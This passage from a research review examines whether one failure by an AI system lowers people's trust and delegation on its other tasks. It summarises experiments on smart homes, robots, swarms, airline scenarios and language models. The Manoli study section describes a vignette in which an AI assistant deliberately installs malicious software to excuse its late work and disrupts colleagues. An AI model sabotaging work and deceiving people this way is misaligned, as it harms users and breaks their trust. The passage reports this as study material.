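These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show whether a single model is equally good at different tasks. Suppose three assistants get 90%, 92% and 94% of grammar corrections right, and 30%, 40% and 50% of travel plans. The correlation between the tasks is perfect, but every assistant is far worse at travel than at grammar. Factor analyses usually put all benchmarks on a common scale with the same average, which removes this difference. A user can infer that the best of the three at grammar is probably also the best at travel, but not that it plans trips well.

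*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gives an example of uneven ability in realistic work. The study randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent. The teams produced 11,024 ads. Human-AI teams wrote better text, but human-human teams produced better images. Both kinds of team could use the same image generator, DALL-E 3, so the difference probably lies in how the teams requested and chose images.

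In the human-AI teams, people who delegated more had better text but not better images. Someone who left the images to the agent because its writing impressed them could not expect better images. This is only an association, because Ju and Aral did not randomly assign how much people delegated. The image generator is also no longer new, and a current agent might be weak at something else.

### How people generalise from a single answer

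How far it is sensible to carry a judgement of an AI from one task to another may depend on how closely the tasks are related, so it matters whether people can judge this. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

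For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers had to look for pairs that were likely to change people's minds and use those more often. People were fairly consistent about which pairs changed their beliefs. A small language model trained on their judgements identified these pairs much better than a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.81 and the rule scored 0.60.

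This doesn't prove that people judge most tasks separately, because one answer from the AI is very little evidence. Under the worked example's assumptions, a single failure on B should lower the estimate for A by about 4 points, and a single success should raise it by about 2. Many participants may not have bothered to report such a small change.

The calculation also helps explain why people reacted more to errors. In the trained model, the chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If people expect an AI to succeed, a failure is more surprising than a success and should change their minds more. A stronger reaction to failure is therefore not, by itself, a sign of bias.

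Vafa and colleagues then examined how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight language models. When overestimating and underestimating a model counted equally, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 had the lowest score, because people expected too much of it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse in high-stakes use.

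The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the high-stakes setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs. The expectations came from the trained model, not directly from people. GPT-4 is also several generations old now, so the ranking has little bearing on current systems.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identify a more specific error. They propose that people judge an AI system as they would judge a student, by estimating a single level of ability from its successes and failures. Failing an easy question suggests low ability more strongly than failing a hard one, and passing a hard question suggests high ability more strongly than passing an easy one. This is sound if the person knows which questions are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people instead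 use a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

At λ = 0, people judge difficulty correctly. At λ = 1, they assume that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call full projection.

Researchers measured how often adults got each of 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered more than 82% correctly, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the questions. But the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only 65% of the hardest.

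People also learned from ChatGPT's answers as the theory predicts. In the experiment's second part, participants saw ChatGPT pass or fail one question and then revised their prediction for another. The published regression implies that a success on a hard question raised their expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions would be reasonable if the test-taker were human, but a question's difficulty for humans did not predict how this version of ChatGPT would do.

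In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, full projection also prevents a company from settling on giving an AI system only the kind of problem it does better than the company's staff. Suppose the company can give the system easy problems, hard problems, both or neither. If it gives the system only hard problems, it forms a single estimate of the system's ability from the results. If that estimate is higher than the ability of its staff, the company concludes that the system is better at the easy problems too. If it is lower, the company concludes that the system is worse at both.

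A decision to delegate nothing to the system is always stable, because the company then sees no results that could change its mind. The same problem limits the worked example's reassuring conclusion that evidence from B should count for less as evidence on A accumulates, because a user who stops delegating A may never collect that evidence.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the tendency towards all-or-nothing decisions by presenting the same AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to others as a "black box". The AI solved 66% of problems, whether they were easy or hard for people. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. Participants assigned 60 practice problems to a human or the AI, saw whether each choice succeeded, and then decided who should do ten problems of each kind.

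The best decision was to give the AI only the hard problems, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving it everything would yield 13.2, and giving it nothing 10.1. In a sample of 117 people, 34% of those who met Morgan gave it everything, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard error, is roughly 4 to 35 points.

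The black box also made people less optimistic about the AI in general, but the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for people's initial expectations. People in a larger first sample of 309 also delegated everything to the black box less often, but they were no more likely to choose the best arrangement. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so the second sample saw the two kinds of problem labelled "grade school" and "high school". The evidence that a less human presentation improves decisions therefore comes mainly from the smaller second sample.

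The 2025 revision of the paper also reports a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. Potential users lost more trust in the AI and engaged with it less after unhelpful answers that were less like what a person would expect, even though these were no less informative than other unhelpful answers. Projection clearly affected beliefs in the mathematics experiment, but the more recent diagram study by Anthis and colleagues suggests that it may not always change behaviour.

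### Costs that functions share

People can also have good reasons to decide about several functions together without changing their beliefs about any of them. One licence often covers everything an assistant does. Suppose it costs €20 a month, and a user values the help with grammar at €15 and the help with travel at €12, or €27 in total. If the help with travel becomes useless, the help with grammar alone isn't worth €20, so the user cancels and corrects their own letters. They have stopped delegating grammar because the assistant got worse at travel, which violates choice independence, but they have not made a mistake.

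Checking can work the same way. A firm may need to spend several hours a month reading about updates and testing the system, however many functions it uses. If two functions together justify that time but neither does alone, a failure in one is a reason to stop using both.

This reasoning applies to the decision to adopt or keep the system. Once the user has paid for the month, the fee is the same whatever they delegate, so it gives them no reason to correct a letter themselves if the assistant would do it better. Shared costs also can't explain the spillover in the crop experiment, where using the AI was free. Dreyfuss and Raux's model leaves out shared costs as well, since it assumes that using one agent for both tasks costs nothing extra. A company that adopts a system for everything or nothing may therefore be projecting human difficulty onto it, or trying to get enough use from it to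 justify the price.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that when there are many tasks, it is reasonable for people with limited attention to track one overall ability instead of a success rate for each task. Someone who uses an assistant for fifty different things cannot keep an accurate record for each. They might keep separate records for the few tasks where a mistake would be serious and rely on a general impression for the rest.

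## How far does spillover reach, and what limits it?

One failure does not always reduce people's trust in everything else a system does. In a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (2023), Atchley had participants supervise three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. In the second of three blocks, the automation became less reliable at one task, which involved animals. Participants lost trust in the automation for that task only. In the gauge studies, by contrast, one faulty aid lowered trust in similar aids beside it.

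The thesis is weak evidence, however. Atchley reports that coding problems with the dial task "compromised the findings", and distrust could have spread to only two tasks. The spillover may also have been too small to notice. Biswas and colleagues used grammar, travel and picture tasks that were just as different from one another, and the assistant's accuracy on one still slightly affected what people expected of the next. Atchley also tried to repair participants' trust before the third block, but this failed even for the animal task, so the thesis can't show whether a successful repair would spread.

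### One voice or four

The smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues also tested whether people separate a system's functions more readily when a different agent seems to run each one. The 82 students could set the lights in each room by hand or delegate them to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room and perfectly everywhere else.

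The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of trials in which participants used the automation, before and after the living room became unreliable. The figures for the reliable rooms are averages of the three published values.

| | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Trust, three reliable rooms | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
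| Use, three reliable rooms | 34% → 51% | 36% → 35% |

With four voices, trust fell clearly only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms changed too, rising by about 19 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because participants' view of those three rooms changed when the living room became unreliable. The increase is the opposite of the "pull down" in the gauge studies and resembles the unexpected rise in the crop experiment. Lopez and colleagues cite one earlier study, by Ross in 2008, in which people also found a reliable subsystem more trustworthy once it was paired with an unreliable one.

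The rise may have had little to do with the living room. Participants rated their trust at only about 46 after 12 flawless trials, so it could still have grown a lot with experience, and no group used a system that stayed reliable throughout for comparison. Experience alone should also have raised trust in the four-voice group, but it did not. This may be because those participants had to get to know each assistant separately, while participants with one assistant could judge the rooms jointly, credit it with its successes in all of them, and learn faster that the automation usually worked.

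Keeping the rooms separate did not help the four-voice group judge them more accurately. After 60 trials without an error in the three reliable rooms, they still rated their trust there at 42 out of 100. The one-voice group's rating of 65 was closer to the trust that the automation's record justified.

Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of voices affected trust but not use. For use, they tested whether the gap between the living room and the other rooms grew by different amounts in the two groups. It grew by about 24 percentage points with one voice and 11 with four, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.295). With 41 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Average use in the reliable rooms also changed much as trust did, rising by 17 points with one voice and falling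 by 2 with four. It is therefore too early to say that separate voices change only what people report.

### Damaged robots in a swarm

A robotic swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours. It is an extreme case for component-specific trust because a person deals with the swarm as a whole and rarely with a single robot. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how degraded the robots in a swarm were and asked each participant to judge swarms in different conditions.

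Participants were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms, even when the analysis accounted for how well the swarms found their targets. They also thought these swarms were less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring terrain efficiently. Capiola and colleagues take the results for reliance, target finding and exploration as support for system-wide trust.

However, someone who judged every robot separately could have given the same answers. A swarm with more damaged robots has fewer working ones in reserve, so it may do worse later even if it finds just as many targets now. Evidence of spillover would have to come from people's trust in the undamaged robots. The study also measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real swarm.

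### Three explanations for merging functions

Spillover may occur because people form a single mental model of the whole system. Lopez and colleagues describe a mental model as a user's knowledge of how a system's parts cause its effects. Users build this model partly from the interface, which may reveal little about how the software is organised. For example, a car's cruise control contains many algorithms but looks like one function. If an assistant uses the same voice for every task, users may blame a bad itinerary on the assistant as a whole rather than on its travel planning.

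Another explanation is that keeping track of each function separately takes effort. Lopez and colleagues note that studies finding system-wide trust often gave participants little time, a hard main task or a second task. They suggest that people with more freedom in how they use a system may also be freer to judge its parts separately.

People may also generalise by similarity. If so, a failure on one task lowers trust on similar tasks, and it doesn't matter much whether the same agent does both.

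These explanations imply different limits on spillover. If spillover occurs because people see a single agent, giving functions separate identities should reduce it, even when the functions do the same job. If it occurs because judging each function separately takes effort, it should shrink when people have time and few functions to follow. If it occurs because tasks are similar, it should fade as tasks become less alike, and it should cross from one system to another when both do similar work.

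Effort alone does not explain the results. Participants in one gauge study still judged the aids as a whole after the researchers removed the flying task. The smart-home participants had no time limit, had only four rooms to follow, and were almost completely confident that they could set the lights themselves, yet trust in all four rooms changed in the one-voice group. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal about freedom directly by giving some people more choice than others over how to use the same system.

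### How similar the tasks are

The most direct evidence on similarity comes from a study of human-robot interaction. Soh, Xie and colleagues studied 32 people in two settings (*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, 2018). In one, a real robot with an arm picked up household objects and moved around a room. In the other, a simulated self-driving car parked and drove in virtual reality. Each setting had 12 tasks, which participants sorted into two categories (such as picking up objects and moving around) and two levels of difficulty.

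Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three tasks. They then watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks of a single category and difficulty, and rated their trust in it on the original three again. One of the three matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, one differed only in difficulty, and one differed only in category.

In both settings, trust changed significantly more for tasks in the same category as the demonstration than for tasks in the other category. Participants also cited similarity between tasks when explaining their ratings. One who had seen the robot handle a bottle trusted it with a can because the two had similar shapes.

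Soh and colleagues also conclude that some trust transfers even to the other category, because trust there changed by more than zero. This evidence is less convincing than it sounds because they measured change as an absolute difference, so a rating that rose from 4 to 5 and one that fell from 4 to 3 both counted as a change of 1. Slightly inconsistent answers would therefore produce an average above zero even if no trust transferred. The comparison between categories doesn't have this problem, since inconsistency should affect both about equally.

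Spillover also depended on task difficulty. People who saw the car succeed at a difficult task expected it to manage easier ones, but success at an easy task did less to convince them about harder ones. After a success, trust in a harder task differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 2.43 points on average, compared with 1.25 points for an easier task. After failures, the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust spreading more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

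One of the models that Soh and colleagues built from these results gives the similarity explanation a precise form. It places every task in an abstract space, where tasks that people consider alike lie close together, and updates trust by Bayes' rule. If d is the distance between a task that a person has seen and one they haven't, a single demonstration moves the model's score for the unseen task by

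exp(−d²)

times as much as its score for the task the person saw. At a distance of 0, the two scores move equally. At 0.5, the unseen task moves 78% as much, and at 1.5 it moves only 11% as much. (These distances are illustrative. The model learns the real ones from people's ratings and from descriptions of the tasks.) The model then converts its scores into levels of trust between 0 and 1.

This factor plays the same role as the correlation between tasks in the earlier Bayesian example. The formula is symmetric between the two tasks, so it cannot explain why success at a hard task is stronger evidence about an easy one than the reverse. Soh and colleagues addressed this by setting lower starting expectations for tasks that people think are beyond the robot. Their models predicted trust for new tasks and new people better than earlier models, which had given each robot a single level of trust.

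The study also shows that a general questionnaire is a poor measure of trust in separate functions. Participants' overall trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstration, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks in the other category.

Soh and colleagues varied how similar the tasks were while keeping the robot the same, so their study is better evidence on this limit than the Huntsville thesis. But participants had seen only two demonstrations and had no direct evidence about the tasks they rated, so the study does not show whether similarity still matters once people have watched a system do both tasks many times, as participants in the crop experiment had.

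### Separate identities

Making components look different may not be enough to get people to judge them separately. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which participants identified targets with the help of four drones. The drones looked alike for half of the participants and differed in colour, size and wing shape for the rest. In both groups, trust ratings and how often participants followed the drones' advice showed system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each machine as just another drone.

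Similarity can explain this, because all the drones did the same job. But the job was also the same in all four rooms of the smart home, and there people's trust in one assistant stayed separate from their trust in the others. Perhaps people take a different name and voice as signs of a separate agent, but not a different wing. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the task and how much choice participants had, so only a study that varied both looks and voices could settle the question.

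The smart-home experiment also does not show which part of an identity matters. The four-voice group heard four voices, learned four names and saw four assistants listed on the screen, each responsible for one room. A written list of separate assistants might have worked just as well without any voices. And since each assistant did the same kind of work, the experiment does not show whether separate identities would help when one system does very different jobs, which people already have a reason to judge separately.

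### Expertise and experience

Evidence on expertise is weaker because researchers have mostly compared people who already differed. The fighter pilots who kept trusting reliable drones when another was unreliable may have done so because of their training, but pilots also differ from students in other ways. The crop experiment cannot show whether experts separate an AI's functions better than novices do, because everyone received the same rule.

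Three kinds of expertise could reduce spillover. Someone who knows the task can recognise an AI's errors and judge its work directly. Someone who knows the technology may have a better idea of which functions share a cause of failure. Someone who has used one particular system for months has a long record of its performance on each function. But knowledge of the technology could also increase spillover, if an expert knows that two functions depend on the same component.

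Soh and colleagues found modest evidence that participants who reported more experience with robots trusted the robots more at the start. They found no clear association between experience and how much the demonstrations changed participants' overall trust. The study had only 32 participants and did not randomly assign experience, so these results are weak evidence for or against an effect of experience.

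Whether practice with a particular system limits spillover is also untested. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies in this field that ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. This fits the idea that people learn to tell functions apart with time. But at least two of the three used the simulated pasteurisation plant, so the results could be due to the plant rather than the extra days. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some people use a system for an hour and others use the same system for a week.

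### From one AI system to others

If people generalise by similarity, they may also hold one system's failure against other systems, which would matter to a user who wants to replace a bad assistant with a better one. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) uses a survey-based experiment covering several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people averse to unrelated algorithms. Using unrelated algorithms makes the test demanding, since algorithms built for the same job might well share a weakness. The study also examines whether the effect depends on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

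*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes 13 experiments by Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) on algorithms with similar responsibilities. More than 3,000 online participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. They generalised an AI's mistake to other AIs more than they generalised a person's mistake to other people. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to people seeing algorithms as a more uniform group than humans.

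This does not show whether people trust algorithms too little after a failure. An error at one welfare agency is a good reason to worry about another if both bought their software from the same supplier, and the same is true of two caseworkers who had the same training. To tell which generalisation goes too far, we would need to know how often errors occur together among algorithms and among people.

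### Judging an AI's morals

A system can fail because it is incapable or because it does something that people consider wrong. Soh and colleagues distinguish a machine's performance from its integrity and study only performance, assuming that the robot does not try to deceive. The type of failure could affect how far doubt spreads to other tasks. A badly planned trip mainly casts doubt on an assistant's travel planning, while an assistant that sabotages its user's work gives that user a reason to worry about every job it does.

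Manoli and colleagues tested how far moral judgements spread beyond a single AI. In their first study, 720 US adults read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work, and this disrupted its colleagues. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated both that assistant and its group in general (chatbots or personal assistants) on several scales from 1 to 7.

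After reading about the sabotage, participants thought the whole group more likely to act immorally. The average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The rise was about 0.4 points larger for chatbots, but not significantly so (p = 0.07). The published standard errors are consistent with a difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7 points, so spillover could be equal for both groups or noticeably larger for AI, as Longoni and colleagues would predict.

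The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Ezal's sabotage raised the rating of AIs' tendency to act immorally from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Participants who read about a harmful AI also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern (3.65 versus 4.28). The drop for humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

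The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe is in how much one act changed participants' moral opinion of AIs compared with humans. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants still thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

The difference could arise because most people know far less about AI systems than about humans. They have already seen plenty of good and bad human behaviour, so one more bad act should hardly change their view of humanity. A single act by an AI should count for more. Manoli and colleagues mention this possibility and the idea that people see AIs as a uniform group, but they tested neither. Compared with their first study, their second also changed the assistant's name and the breadth of the group, and had participants rate both humans and AIs, so it is unclear which change stopped the spillover between humans.

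For the second study, the paper reports a highly significant fall in people's belief that AIs act morally (p < 0.001), but the fall was only 0.22 points, and the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.1. The effects for immoral behaviour are much larger and don't have this problem.

Both studies measured participants' moral opinions, not whether they would delegate anything to another AI. Someone might think worse of AIs in general after reading about Ezal and still use a grammar checker that has always worked well.

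### From machines to people

Spillover can also reach the people around a machine. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice (2016) asked 392 online participants, half from India and half from the United States, to imagine being on a commercial flight. In one version, the automated system for the oxygen masks failed. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, four other devices, the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance staff and the airline's chief executive.

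The failure lowered trust in both the other devices and the people. Even with the mask ratings excluded, the failure accounted for about 18% of the variation in trust that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. Mehta and Rice interpret this as passengers treating the airline's machines and staff as one system.

Some of these judgements may instead have been reasonable inferences about who was responsible. Maintenance staff are supposed to find faulty equipment before a flight, and Mehta and Rice suggest that passengers may hold the chief executive responsible for the airline's attitude to safety. A loss of trust in the flight attendants is harder to explain this way.

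Emotion may also explain spillover. On a scale from −3 to +3, American participants' feelings about the flight averaged −1.30 when the masks failed and 1.16 when nothing went wrong, while Indian participants' feelings averaged −0.51 and 1.03. Among the Americans, the failure correlated with lower trust in the people (−0.44), but the association almost disappeared (0.05) once the analysis accounted for feelings. If bad feelings cause people to rate everything lower, spillover would not require them to believe that the failure reflects on the pilot.

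But this analysis cannot show that feelings came first. Participants reported both their feelings and their trust after reading the same story, and people who lose trust in a flight crew would also feel worse about the flight. *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident* found less support for the emotional explanation. An accident at one airline lowered trust in all airlines, but emotion helped to explain this in only three of the cases the paper examined.

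The effect also seems to run from people to machines. In a later study, *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Dunbar and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people to imagine that their plane began to descend unexpectedly and the pilot then admitted making a mistake. They trusted the automated devices less than people who imagined an uneventful flight did. This counts against the idea that spillover requires people to see a group of machines as alike, because a pilot and a landing gear have little in common except being on the same plane.

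### Imagined failures and actual use

The studies of AI systems, airline staff and other airlines rely largely on ratings, often of an imagined situation. In the gauge experiments, people worked with simulated equipment, a difference that Winter, Rice and colleagues point out in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*. Agreeing with an aid or checking a gauge affected the task, whereas lowering a rating of an imaginary pilot had no consequences, and nobody in the rating studies had to decide whether to board a plane.

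Imagined scenarios probably also exaggerate spillover compared with regular use. A participant who reads about failed oxygen masks knows nothing about that plane's autopilot, but someone who has used an assistant daily for a year has direct evidence to weigh against one failure.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that trust transfers between tasks within one system. Soh and colleagues report transfer in later experiments, where they recorded how often people took over from the robot and attached bonuses and penalties to the results. There is less evidence about behaviour towards anything other than the failed system. Manoli and colleagues cite a study in which people who had used a conversational assistant that made factual errors were less likely to keep taking part in a group discussion. This suggests that a failure can affect behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, but withdrawing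 from a discussion is different from refusing to delegate a task to another AI.

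## What follows for AI systems used in several roles?

If people judge an AI system by its overall record, a gap in its accuracy between two tasks can lead one person to use it too little and another too much. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on task A and 50% on task B, and both tasks come up equally often. Maria is right 75% of the time on either task, and Tom is right 65% of the time. The table compares their results when they judge the AI by its average of 70% with their results when they judge it task by task.

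| Person | Judges the AI by | Delegates | Result on A | Result on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Its average | Neither task | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Maria | Each task | A only | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Tom | Its average | Both tasks | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Tom | Each task | A only | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

Maria and Tom each lose 7.5 points by judging the AI on A and B together, because Maria relies on it too little for A and Tom relies on it too much for B. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes a mistake like Tom's to the "illusion of universal competence" that general-purpose language models can foster.

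Maria and Tom both need to trust the AI more on A than on B, so telling people to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help. If a training course raised Maria's general trust above 75%, she would delegate both tasks and her average would fall to 70%. If a warning lowered Tom's general trust below 65%, he would delegate neither and his average would fall to 65%.

### What an improvement to one function is worth

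A developer can describe the value of a system to its users with a simple formula. For each task, write h for the user's own accuracy, a for the AI's accuracy and d for the share of the task that the user delegates. The total value is then the sum over all tasks of

h + d × (a − h)

where a − h is the AI's advantage over the user. If the AI gets better at B, the total changes by

(old d on B × rise in a on B) + (rise in d on B × new advantage on B) + (rise in d on A × advantage on A)

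When the AI improves at B, users get better results on the B tasks they already delegated. They gain or lose on the B tasks they newly delegate, depending on whether the AI is now better at them than they are. They also gain on A if their better impression of the AI leads them to delegate more A tasks. Under choice independence, the gain on A is zero and the developer can value each function separately.

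When people fully average, the gain on A can be large, as in Maria's case. Raising the AI's accuracy on B from 50% to 70% lifts its average to 80%, so she starts delegating everything. She loses 5 points on B, where the AI is still worse than she is, but gains 15 on A, so her overall result rises from 75% to 80%.

Improving an AI system can also make results worse. Suppose people who are right 75% of the time on task B delegate 10% of it to an AI that is right 50% of the time. The AI improves to 60%, and they now delegate 40%. Overall accuracy on B falls from 72.5% to 69%, because people hand over more work to a system that is still less accurate than they are. The calculus example by Vafa and colleagues works the same way.

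Spillover between tasks seems to be much weaker than it would be if people fully averaged an AI's performance across tasks. In the crop experiment with continuous noise, a good AI was worth about 8 coins a round on the hard crop, because participants delegated 78% of their predictions and the AI's advantage was about 10 units. Its good record on the hard crop added only about 0.6 coins on the easy crop.

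Spillover matters more if people do the strong task far more often than the weak one. Suppose an assistant is 25 points better than its user at grammar, and the user delegates 40% of their trips. Making the assistant 10 points more accurate at travel improves the average trip by 4 points. If delegation responds as weakly as Biswas and colleagues' results imply, the same change raises delegation of grammar by about 0.4 percentage points, which improves the average letter by 0.1 points. For someone who writes 50 letters for every trip, that adds up to 5 points, slightly more than the gain on travel. But someone who writes that many letters also sees plenty of direct evidence of how well the assistant handles grammar, which should weaken the spillover.

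The formula assumes that the people who change what they delegate are typical users. It also treats delegation as a series of small decisions, so it would understate the effect if a bad function led a company to drop the whole system.

### Specialising in what people do badly

A developer might give up some accuracy on tasks that people do well to gain accuracy on tasks they do badly. Under choice independence, users who notice new mistakes in an easy task do that task themselves, delegate more of the hard task, and treat every other task as before. Erlei and colleagues point out that the case for such specialisation depends on this assumption. Without it, the new mistakes could also make people delegate less of the hard task, which would waste some of the improvement, or less of tasks whose accuracy did not change.

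The experiments don't support a general rule about which way the effect goes. When the AI in the crop experiment failed at the easy crop, delegation of the hard crop was 5 points lower with continuous noise and 11 points higher with rare noise. These results are 16 points apart, more than chance would easily produce, so their average, a rise of 3 points (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 9), may not describe either environment.

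Erlei and colleagues suggest that a system far better than people at some tasks might benefit from getting worse at the tasks people do well. That suggestion depends on the rise in one of the two environments. A developer who made a system worse for this reason could find that people use it less.

Users may also differ in how they react. In an exploratory analysis of their diagram study, Anthis and colleagues found that whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI. They propose that people's reactions depend on how well an AI's pattern of strengths matches their expectations, and on how clearly they perceive that pattern. If so, a company that tests a specialised model only with enthusiasts could miss how newcomers will respond.

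### Reliability figures for each task

Most tests of remedies measure whether people rely better on an AI within one task, not whether its failures on another task still affect that reliance. The clearest evidence of reduced spillover comes from older research on automation, where feedback on each drone in a group weakened but did not remove the effect of an unreliable one.

For language models, Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how accurate the system is in each domain, or how many of its answers in the current session were correct. They tested neither idea, but there is a good argument for providing this information. The more a user knows about the AI's record on one task, the less its record on other tasks should matter when deciding whether to delegate that task. A trustworthy figure based on thousands of tests could give a new user that knowledge immediately, provided the tests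 resemble the user's own work.

However, people may not use the figures this way. Participants in the crop experiment saw a separate chart of the AI's errors for each crop, yet still let its performance on one crop influence their decisions about the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, take this as a sign that showing people the difference is not enough. But all the participants saw both charts, so the experiment did not test whether the charts reduced spillover.

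*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that information about a system's accuracy can increase reliance on it and that expressions of uncertainty can reduce reliance. Whether either change is an improvement depends on the person and the task, since Maria needs to rely on the AI more for A and Tom needs to rely on it less for B.

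If a company can publish only a few figures, it might start with functions that people trust more than they should. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that they trusted ChatGPT most for summarising, coding and gathering information. Their overall trust correlated most strongly with trust in its ability to provide sources, even though it was known for errors in citations. The survey can't show whether students based their general opinion partly on this weak function or whether those who trusted ChatGPT in general also trusted its sources.

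### Information at the moment of delegation

Knowing how accurate an AI is may not help people who don't know how accurate they would be themselves. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 people in the US in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 people. For each person, they chose whether to judge for themselves if that person earned more than $50,000 a year or leave the decision to an AI. They then classified all 12 themselves, including those they had delegated, so the researchers could compare their accuracy with the AI's.

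Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group got no extra information. The second could look up how income was distributed for each attribute, such as how many people with a PhD earned more than $50,000. The third could look up how often the AI was right for each attribute, and the fourth had both kinds of information. The table compares the groups with extra information to the group without it.

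| Information | Change in team accuracy | Change in cases delegated (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| About incomes only | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| About the AI only | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Only the group with both kinds of information was significantly more accurate than the group with none (p = 0.003 after correction). It also did significantly better than either group with only one kind. The gain of 7.2 points is nearly one more correct answer out of 12.

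Participants who had information about both the AI and incomes got more answers right than those who had only the information about the AI. They did so while delegating slightly less, although the AI was more accurate than the participants and delegating more could have improved their results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people with both kinds of information chose better which cases to delegate. Some of the gain may also have come from more accurate answers on the cases they kept, since the information about incomes was useful for the task.

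Participants who had both kinds of extra information reported significantly more mental effort than those who had neither. Showing two charts before every request would be impractical for an assistant with twenty functions.

The study shows that better information can improve reliance within one task. The AI did only that task, so the study can't show whether such information also reduces spillover. It does suggest that telling users how reliable the AI is at grammar would work better if they also saw some evidence of how many errors they miss themselves. This fits the formula, in which the value of delegating a task depends on the AI's advantage over the user, not just its accuracy.

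### Sample results before first use

Biswas and colleagues also suggest showing people a few representative examples of each task before they start using a system, but they did not test this either. In the crop experiment, 30 examples for each crop did not prevent spillover, although nobody compared this with a shorter introduction. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* gives another reason for doubt, because participants still expected an AI's abilities to be closely related after seeing evidence that they were not.

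Slow learning would also make a short demonstration less effective. Suppose a bad travel plan leaves a user expecting the assistant to be right about grammar 60% of the time, and the user gives that belief the same weight as ten earlier trials. The user working alone is right 70% of the time, and the assistant is right in 90% of demonstrations. Under Bayes' rule, the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy would reach 70% after about five examples. A user who changes their estimate only half as much as Bayes' rule implies, as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, would need about 20.

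### Separate interfaces and a less human appearance

Giving each function its own identity might stop one function's failure from lowering trust in the others, but it can also leave trust in the reliable functions too low, as in the smart home with four voices.

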